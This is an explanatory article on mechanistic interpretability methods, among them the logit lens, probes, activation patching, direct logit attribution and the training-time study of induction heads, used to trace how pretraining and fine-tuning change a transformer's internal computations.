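# Tools for tracing how training changes the internal computations of language models

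## Transformers, training and the problem of tracing change

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most current language models are transformers, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure but not the resulting computation, which nobody can see by looking at the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that computation is. Some of them follow it through training to find out what a given stretch of training added, removed or rerouted.

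Testing a model's behaviour before and after training cannot establish how its internal computations changed. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on a general method and the other on a brittle shortcut. Similarly, when a model stops giving a bad answer, training may have removed the mechanism that produced it or only stopped that mechanism from affecting the output.

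### One prompt through the network

A tokeniser, a fixed program outside the network, splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a set vocabulary. A typical tokeniser splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one for each word. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the rows for these five. The resulting five vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and to which every later component adds its output. In the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. *Week 1*, a set of course notes from Northeastern University, shows this process as a grid of states, with a column for each token.

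Each layer makes two additions to the stream h, one from its attention heads and one from its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

An attention head moves information between positions. At the position of "is", the head multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a query. A second matrix turns the vector at each position so far into a key. The head scores each position by taking the dot product of the query with that position's key and dividing by the square root of the head's width, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, maps the result back to full width, and adds it to the stream at "is". A head that puts a weight of 0.8 on "France" therefore mostly copies what it extracts from the "France" position. A head can read only from the current and earlier positions,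 and only at the same depth. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a head sometimes has to recompute something because an earlier position computes it only in a later layer.

The MLP processes each position separately. Its first matrix compares the vector with many patterns, a non-linear function determines how strongly each pattern activates, and the second matrix adds a vector for each pattern, scaled by that strength. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a memory lookup, with the patterns as keys. In the example prompt, an MLP might add information related to Paris at "France" and a later head might carry it to "is", but real models can spread such work over many heads and layers, and only experiments on a given model can establish the route.

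Before each of these steps, the model also normalises the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that leaves out the subtraction. The division makes it harder to treat the stream as a plain sum, because the divisor depends on every entry in the vector. The usual remedy, which Barez and colleagues adopt, is to hold the divisor fixed for a given input and fold the remaining operations into the neighbouring matrices.

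After the last layer comes the readout, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

where LN is layer normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Each row of W_U belongs to one vocabulary token, and its dot product with the normalised vector is that token's logit, or raw score. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens, that "Paris" gets a logit of 9, "Lyon" 6 and "the" 5. The probabilities come out at about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The model takes its next-token prediction from the last position, "is", since no other position has access to the whole prompt.

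The readout is linear once the normalisation is fixed, and the final vector is a sum, so the logit for "Paris" is the sum of contributions from each head, each MLP and the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues set out this decomposition in full. Many interpretability tools work on the residual stream because of it. The logit lens, for instance, applies the readout to the stream before the last layer.

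### What training does to the weights

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the model processes large amounts of text and predicts the next token at each position. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.94, the loss is about 0.06. At a probability of 0.01, it would be about 4.6. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the current batch of text, and the process repeats with another batch. The models in the Pythia suite, which was built for research, went through 143,000 such steps. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

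Everything after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, with much the same loss as in pretraining. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation, a common form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers combine these stages in different ways. Each stage normally edits the weights that pretraining produced, so its changes are not stored in a separate part of the model where they could be inspected on their own.

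Training stages can also differ considerably in how much they change a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran the same prompts through base models and the models trained from them, then measured the cosine between the two sets of activations, where 1 means an identical direction. Distilled models, which were fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a stronger model, scored 0.79 to 0.96. The available checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 0.9998 or above. This was a preliminary run on a few checkpoints, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about reinforcement learning, although Tsatsos also cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

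A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Anyone who has it can run a prompt to compute the activations, then compare them with those from an earlier or later checkpoint. Two neighbouring checkpoints show that a change happened between them, but not which training examples changed which weights. Public suites such as Pythia made this kind of study practical for pretraining. Fewer checkpoints are available for post-training. Only two of the six model families in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) came with a checkpoint for each stage.

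### Present, used, and produced by what?

When a fine-tuned model answers a question differently from its base model, its activations may hold different information, or the model may use the same information differently. In either case, researchers also want to know which part of the training caused the change. They can easily confuse these three kinds of claim, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

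Researchers use lenses and probes to read what information an activation holds. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a property from recorded activations. To test whether the stream at "France" encodes the country's continent, a researcher would collect prompts that name many countries, record the vector at each country's position, fit the probe on some of the countries and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is recoverable, but it might still reflect the probe's capacity to learn, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed fitting a second probe to random labels and reporting the gap between the two accuracies. Even a large gap does not show whether any later layer uses the information.

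Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on its computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over other prompts, and measures the effect on the model's performance. Ablation can also remove a single direction. If a probe has found the direction w, subtracting (h·w / w·w) w from the activation h removes everything the probe could detect. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. A drop in performance suggests that the model was using what the experimenter removed. Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using it, because a second copy of the information or another pathway may have compensated.

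Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. For example, a researcher can run "The capital of Italy is", save the vector at "Italy" in some layer, and substitute it for the vector at "France" in a run of "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the saved vector carried the country in a form the later layers use. Steering adds a scaled vector to the activations to see how behaviour changes. Often the vector is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt. Steering gives good evidence that a direction can influence behaviour, but somewhat weaker evidence about how the model normally produces that behaviour, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that ordinary prompts never engage.

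None of this identifies which part of training caused a change, though comparing checkpoints narrows down when it happened. To find the cause, researchers have to rerun training with something changed. The basic design is a forked run, in which two or more continuations from the same checkpoint differ in a single factor, such as the data, the data order or the random seed. Forked runs take a lot of compute at realistic scale, so this remains the scarcest of the three kinds of evidence.

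Laubrock used all three in one study. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well in both the base models and their post-trained versions, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 on d′, which measures how well a judge tells two classes apart, in units of standard deviation. In the two model families with checkpoints from each training stage, the change arose during supervised fine-tuning. From the middle layers on, patching activations between checkpoints transferred the change at positions after the text but not at positions within it. But joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another showed that the weights responsible were in the early layers. Since probes could still read authorship from the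 post-trained models, post-training had mainly changed how that information reached the answer.

To test causation, Laubrock fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data, with and without 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. The extra examples improved the models' answers on newspaper and textbook material but inverted their answers on chat messages, making them worse.

The German texts are not public, which limits how well others can check these results. Laubrock therefore repeated the main analyses on public data, using a task that asks whether negated statements are true, and found that post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could decode truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. Together, the two tasks support the claim that post-training changes how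 models use what they represent, but not that it generally improves or worsens that use.

### The correspondence problem

Such comparisons assume that a direction in activation space means the same thing at different checkpoints. This assumption can fail because training can move or rotate a representation while the model goes on using it exactly as before. A tool fitted to one checkpoint then gives wrong results on the next.

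Suppose that in a two-dimensional representation at an early checkpoint, the vector (1, 0) stands for "this is a capital city", and a researcher fits a readout r = (1, 0). The dot product is 1, so the feature is present. Further training rotates the representation by 90 degrees, moving the same meaning to (0, 1). The later layers rotate too, so they still get 1 and the output is unchanged. But the old readout now gives 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model has lost the concept. If the rotation had been 180 degrees, the old readout would have given −1, which the researcher could misread as the opposite of "this is a capital city".

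Networks have this freedom because matrices can absorb rotations. Ferrando and colleagues give the simplest case, a network that computes xW₁W₂. Inserting a rotation O and its inverse, to get xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, changes the intermediate activations but not the output. A non-linear function that acts on each coordinate separately, like the one inside an MLP, breaks this symmetry, which gives more reason to expect an individual neuron to keep its meaning. The residual stream has no such function acting on it directly.

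A probe can keep working after training rotates the direction it reads. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a fixed probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the signal. Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe from safe requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to distilled and instruction-tuned successors. The direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, which should leave 82% to 96% of the separation. On the prompt set used to train the probes, their AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by at most 0.027.

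*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from experiments on small models. Probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still present, because an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) from the new activations to the old restored the probes in all nine cases. Dingeto fitted the map without labels, so it cannot have learned the classification itself. Small size alone probably does not explain the gap between the two results, since Dingeto cites concurrent work by Duan (2026) that reports the same drift in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The gap may depend on the kind of property being probed. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in a second test set, which suggests that they were partly detecting a broad impression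 of harm. A probe for a broad distinction may still work after a rotation of the activations that would break a probe for a specific fact. This is a guess, and nobody has yet run the two set-ups side by side.

Researchers also disagree about whether rotation explains all of the drift. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. An autoencoder trained on one small model did worse on an independently trained twin than guessing the average activation would. A single rotation restored almost all of its original accuracy, and McCann reports that rotation also explains the differences between checkpoints of one training run. In Dingeto's experiments, however, rotation alone accounted for only about half of the drift, and the rest required stretching or shearing in some dimensions.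 McCann's largest models have 70 million parameters, and McCann identifies replication in models with more than 10 billion as the open test.

The simplest way to tell whether information has moved or been lost is to train a new probe on the later checkpoint. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the information has moved. In another of Dingeto's experiments, which trained a model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions, the content had disappeared, and new probes lost accuracy too. Researchers can also mistake an old feature that has moved for a new one. Barez and colleagues caution that methods that compare learned dictionaries cannot yet distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one whose direction it changed, so an apparently new feature still needs testing.

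## The logit lens and the residual stream, 2020–2021

The logit lens needs no fitting because it reuses the model's own readout, whereas a probe needs training data, and researchers may have to refit it whenever training changes the representation it reads. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a LessWrong post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Most work on the inside of transformers at the time concerned attention patterns, which show how much each head draws on each position, but nostalgebraist wanted to see what the model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. A commenter later noted that a paper on BERT, an older transformer, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

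### Reading a prediction from every layer

The version of GPT-2 in the post has 48 layers, 1,600 entries in each residual-stream vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The lens applies the model's usual readout to the vector h_ℓ from any layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ))

To use the logit lens, a researcher runs a prompt once, saves the residual stream after every layer at every position, and applies the formula to each saved vector. The usual display is a grid of top-scoring tokens, with a column for each position and a row for each layer. Implementations differ slightly in how they normalise. Nostalgebraist's plots left out the learned scale and offset, while the software described in *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose whether to apply the final normalisation.

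One of nostalgebraist's test passages came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" as an early guess, but the model finally predicted a comma. The correct token was "billion". After "an aut", an intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of roughly the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually near the top of the ranking.

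Nostalgebraist also found that the early layers almost never seemed to resemble the input, but the post's original claim that the model abruptly discarded the input token was too strong. That claim relied on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a distribution q with a reference p by averaging log(p/q), weighted by p. With the final output as the reference, the divergence fell sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly. Two readers suggested repeating the comparison with the input as the reference, since KL divergence is not symmetric and does not measure distance along a path. The jump was then much smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Nostalgebraist added these results to the post.

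In another test, the prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma", then repeated it up to the word "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed that token only in the last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the stream preserved the token very well, so the model had the information long before the lens showed it at the position where it had to predict the word. A token's absence from the lens output at one position is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't have it.

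Nostalgebraist noted that the logit lens would return gibberish if the network rotated its residual stream from layer to layer. This is the correspondence problem again, between layers instead of checkpoints. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 might avoid such rotations. First, each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the existing directions alone is easy to learn. Second, weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, favours many small changes over a single large one: a change of size 1 in one layer adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Both reasons are plausible, but they should apply to many other transformers too, so trying the lens on other models is a fair test of them.

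### The failure on GPT-Neo

In May 2021, nostalgebraist released a notebook that applied the lens to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They included GPT-Neo, an open family of models with much the same design as GPT-2. There the lens extracted little of use. Nostalgebraist then tried a variant that keeps the last layer, whose update is F_L:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)))

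Nostalgebraist reported that this variant helped dramatically with some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, judged it only partly successful on GPT-Neo. In their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter version, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. They also found that on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, in more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

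They also found that the lens can be biased even where it looks useful. For each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's predictions over a large amount of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match for every token in the vocabulary. In most layers, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which means that the lens gave the tokens the model actually predicts too little probability, by a factor of about 16 to 32 on a weighted geometric average. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias as large as the lens's, a token can gain or lose probability from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so it is unsafe to interpret the sequence of predictions as the model revising its prediction.

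Part of the explanation is that the final vector is h_ℓ plus the updates from all later layers, and the lens sets those updates to zero. If the later layers add nearly the same vector on every prompt, the model may come to depend on that constant, which the lens removes. From 2023, researchers trained corrections for each layer that fix much of this problem.

The same weakness affects comparisons between checkpoints. If fine-tuning moves a constant vector from a late layer to an early one, the final output stays the same, but the lens gives a different result at every layer in between. The lens result can also change because the unembedding or final normalisation changed, even if h_ℓ did not. Researchers can test for this by applying the base and fine-tuned models' readouts to each other's activations. If the difference depends on the readout and not the activations, training changed how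 the model turns its final vector into scores, and the intermediate layer may be unrelated to the difference.

### Transformers as sums of contributions

The lens shows the state of the stream after each layer, but not which components contributed to a prediction. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) addressed this by focusing on each component's contribution to the stream rather than on the stream itself. The group, mostly at Anthropic, analysed transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs.

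"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each component reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another, and whatever a component writes stays there unless a later component removes it. Multiplying the output matrix of an early component by the input matrix of a later one gives "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later component can read what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, too many for each to have its own orthogonal direction.

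The best-known part of the framework divides an attention head in two. At position i, the head adds

head(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j and A_ij is the weight that the head gives to that position. The weights come from

A = softmax(xᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · x)

leaving out the scaling by head width and the mask that hides later positions. The four matrices only ever act in pairs. The product W_QᵀW_K, or QK, determines where the head looks, and W_O·W_V, or OV, determines what it copies from there. In the France example, QK sets the weight of 0.8 on "France", while OV turns the vector at that position into something that favours "Paris".

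Fine-tuning can change a head's attention pattern without changing its OV circuit, or the reverse. If the attention weight on "France" drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and the OV circuit stays the same, the head writes a quarter as much from that position. If the weight stays at 0.8 and the OV circuit changes, the head may write something different, and a researcher who looks only at the attention pattern will see no change.

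This split let Elhage and colleagues explain some odd errors in their one-layer models. A single head predicts both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending from "in" and from "at" back to "keep". Its OV matrix then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", because what the head copies from "keep" does not depend on which word it attends from. So the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights.

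With two layers, heads can also work together, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. A second-layer head reads a stream that already contains the output of the first-layer heads. That output can affect its queries (Q-composition) or its keys (K-composition), and so change where it looks. It can also affect the values (V-composition), and so change what it moves. V-composition is equivalent to a single "virtual head", with attention pattern A₂A₁ and copying matrix OV₂·OV₁. The authors measured K-composition between two heads as

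‖QK₂ · OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ · ‖OV₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In their two-layer model, the main case was K-composition with a head that attends to the previous token. It is a building block of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The team later found that a bug in its software had distorted the diagram of these scores. The corrected version kept the main link but showed more composition than the original, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

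"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledges that its main gap is MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers can multiply matrices through attention layers but not through MLPs, because MLPs apply a non-linear function. They can still measure what an MLP writes to the residual stream, even if they can't explain how the MLP computed it.

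### Direct logit attribution

To see what a head did for a prediction, Elhage and colleagues multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix and recorded the effect on the logit of the next token. The general form of this calculation, which also covers MLPs, is direct logit attribution. It uses the decomposition of the final vector into contributions from the embedding, the heads and the MLPs, here written c_k. Let σ be the divisor in the final normalisation, held fixed for a given prompt, and let u_Paris and u_Rome be the unembedding rows with the rest of the normalisation folded in. The difference between the two logits is then

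logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = Σ_k (u_Paris − u_Rome) · c_k / σ

plus a constant from the learned offset, which is the same for every prompt and which the example here takes to be zero. Each term is one component's direct contribution. Say that an MLP writes (3.0, 1.4) in a two-dimensional stream, that u_Paris is (1, 0) and u_Rome is (0, 1), and that σ is 2. The MLP contributes (3.0 − 1.4) / 2 = 0.8.

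The difference is easier to interpret than a single logit because adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also converts directly to odds: the probability of "Paris" divided by that of "Rome" is e raised to the difference. Here is the calculation for an invented model with one head and one MLP, before and after fine-tuning:

| Direct contribution to "Paris" minus "Rome" | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
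|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention head | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MLP | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Odds of "Paris" over "Rome" | 12.2 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

The fine-tuned model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome", but the odds are lower by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. These odds compare only the two tokens, and both could be unlikely if a third had a much higher probability. The whole drop of 1.2 in the logit difference appears in the MLP's direct contribution, which favoured "Paris" on this prompt before fine-tuning and now favours "Rome".

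The table doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the MLP's weights. The MLP computes its output from the contents of the residual stream, and fine-tuning may have made the head write an additional vector there, at right angles to u_Paris − u_Rome. The head's own contribution would still be 1.2, but the MLP would receive a different input and could give a different output with the same weights. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later layers. The table includes only the direct effect.

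To help find the cause, a researcher could put the base model's MLP into the fine-tuned model and run the prompt again. If the MLP's contribution returns to 0.8, the change in its weights was responsible. If it stays at −0.4, the cause is a change in the MLP's input, and a value in between suggests that both matter. A change in the unembedding could also alter the MLP's contribution, but it would normally alter those of the embedding and the head too. Those were stable, so this explanation is less likely here. Identifying the training examples responsible would take a forked run.

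In real models, the method is often most useful for generating hypotheses. Tufanov and colleagues give OPT-125M a prompt about a war that began in 1732. The MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32, which makes the model predict an end year later than the start. If fine-tuning damaged this ability, that layer would be a sensible place to look first, although one example doesn't establish what the MLP does in general.

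### Normalisation and deletion

Direct logit attribution holds σ fixed for each run, but fine-tuning can change it. The base model in the table has σ equal to 2. If fine-tuning made the MLP write an additional large vector that favours neither city, and σ rose to 2.5, every contribution would shrink by a fifth. The head's contribution would fall from 1.2 to 0.96, even though its output had not changed. The total would fall from 2.5 to 2.0, and the odds from about 12 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore report σ for both. Contributions that all shrink by the same proportion suggest a change in the normalisation, unlike the change in a single contribution shown in the table.

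The same difficulty arises at the normalisation steps inside the network. Elhage and colleagues treat each division as a rescaling of all the paths that pass through it. They acknowledge that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

Later layers can also erase what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in heads and neurons that seemed to read information from the stream and write back its negative. Some MLP neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Tufanov and colleagues showed the MLP in layer 5 of OPT-125M suppressing the input token. In the same model, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens returned input tokens in more than half of the layers, perhaps because much of what it picked up there was information the model had not yet erased.

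Deletion can make direct contributions misleading. If a head adds 1.2 in favour of "Paris" and a later MLP reads that and adds −1.2, the attribution shows two large contributions that cancel. Removing the head would leave the total unchanged rather than lower it by 1.2, because the MLP would have nothing to delete and its −1.2 would disappear too.

### Is the residual stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", and researchers often cite this to justify the logit lens and steering. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disputes the claim in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. A late vector is the sum of all the earlier contributions, each with a weight of 1, but to be of much use to researchers, this would have to help them predict what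 happens when they change something.

Take a steering experiment that adds a vector v to the stream at layer q. One might hope that a later vector h_ℓ simply becomes h_ℓ + v. But every component after layer q now receives a different input, so the new vector is

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + v + Σ_k (c′_k − c_k)

where the sum runs over all components between q and ℓ, and c′_k is what component k writes after the change. The MLPs and the normalisation are non-linear, and attention may draw on other positions differently, so no simple rule gives the size of that sum. In the base model of the table, let v be worth 1.0 in favour of "Paris", inserted just before the MLP. Plain addition predicts a total of 3.5. If the MLP reacts by moving from 0.8 to −0.1, the actual total is 2.6.

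Hewitt also argues that the additive property is trivial. In a network with no residual connections, the current vector is also a weighted sum of the outputs of all layers so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If being such a sum makes a transformer linear, it makes every other network linear too. Each MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, but this doesn't make the transformer linear either, because what follows the multiplication is non-linear. The architecture therefore gives no reason to treat a middle layer's logit lens readout as what the model is about to output.

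The results with GPT-Neo support Hewitt on this point. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo both build the residual stream by addition, but the lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 and poorly on GPT-Neo. How well the lens works must therefore depend largely on what a model learned, which further training could also change.

The argument that the additive property is trivial seems weaker. In a network without residual connections, the sum assigns everything to the last layer, which is uninformative. In GPT-2, it divides the final vector among 48 attention layers, 48 MLPs and the initial embedding, and further among individual heads. Part of the computation is also linear in a narrower sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens if its recorded attention patterns and its normalisation are held fixed. This does not extend to full-sized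 models because they contain MLPs.

Hewitt accepts that the logits are linear in the last layer's output, and that adding vectors to the stream often works surprisingly well in practice, perhaps because residual connections make such behaviour easy to learn. But Hewitt wants each method to be justified by its own results. Direct logit attribution meets this standard when it is used to measure what each component wrote on a given run, because that is simple arithmetic. When a researcher compares two checkpoints, the changes in the components' contributions add up exactly to the change in the logit difference, however non-linear the layers are. To predict what the model would have done if one component had written something else, the researcher has to make the change and run the model again.

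## Induction heads observed during training, 2022

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads by reading the weights of a trained two-layer model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then followed these heads through training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to predict later text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) calls the result a standard reference point for claims about abilities that emerge in pretraining, although later work has narrowed it considerably.

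### Completing A B C A B

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, C followed B the first time, so C is a good guess for the next token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the current position's residual stream. The residual stream at C then contains information about both C and the B before it.

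In a later layer, the induction head at the final B forms a query that matches any position recording B as the previous token. Only C's position matches, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies C and raises C's logit. This is K-composition, because the first head's output changes the second head's keys. A one-layer model can't do this, because its attention scores depend only on the two positions being compared, and neither holds a record of the token before it. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to the first B and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

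The rule that induction heads follow works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it on random ones. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). In ordinary text, a head could pass this test by attending to words that would be plausible next words even without the repetition.

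In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how complete this account is by replacing heads' attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

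### A narrow window early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each over about 10 billion tokens. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots each. To measure in-context learning, they used

score = L(500) − L(50)

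where L(i) is the average loss on the i-th token of a text. If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. (The paper reverses the sign in places.) The difference was less than 0.15 early in training and then grew to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

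Most of that improvement came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. One-layer models had neither the bump nor the induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

Changes on individual tokens also fit the explanation. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model that had passed through the window was better at finishing "Dursleys", which the text repeats. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying would produce that error, while a general improvement in language modelling wouldn't obviously do so.

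After the window, the score hardly changed, and it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models may still use context better, because they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. The mechanism may also vary while the score stays constant, because lowering the loss by 0.4 is probably harder for a model whose loss is already low.

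### Testing whether the circuit causes the ability

Induction heads and in-context learning may develop together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might have learned in this window how to compose layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. In-context learning could then come largely from those other mechanisms. The timing is also weak evidence in the full-scale models, because their snapshots are at least a doubling of training apart and the window is one doubling wide, so it holds hardly more than one snapshot.

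The researchers therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key from the position before:

k′_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at C in the example is almost the same as B's key. The final B can then attend to C without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough.

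If induction heads drive the improvement, smeared keys should let one-layer models show it too, and might make it happen sooner in deeper models. As predicted, the one-layer smeared-key model went through the sudden change that its ordinary control never had, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its control. This is much stronger evidence than the coincidence in time, because the researchers made induction heads easier to form and the improvement shifted as well. The test doesn't fully isolate copying, since a smeared key also lets a head use the previous token for other purposes. The paper presents these models only at one and two layers.

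Ablations gave more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero while holding all attention patterns at their original values, and repeated this for every head in the small models at every snapshot. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score, probably because it made some tokens harder to predict by other means and so left more for in-context learning to contribute. A better score after an ablation therefore does not always mean a better model.

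With MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt the MLPs that read from it, so the researchers treated those ablations as only suggestive. They ran none on the full-scale models because of the cost. Their own grades for the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning fall accordingly:

| Models | Snapshots per model | Head ablations | Evidence, as graded by Olsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
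| Small, attention only | 200 | Yes | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | 200 | Yes | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale | 14 or 15 | No | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples of what induction heads can do in large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Such examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they don't show how much of in-context learning these heads provide.

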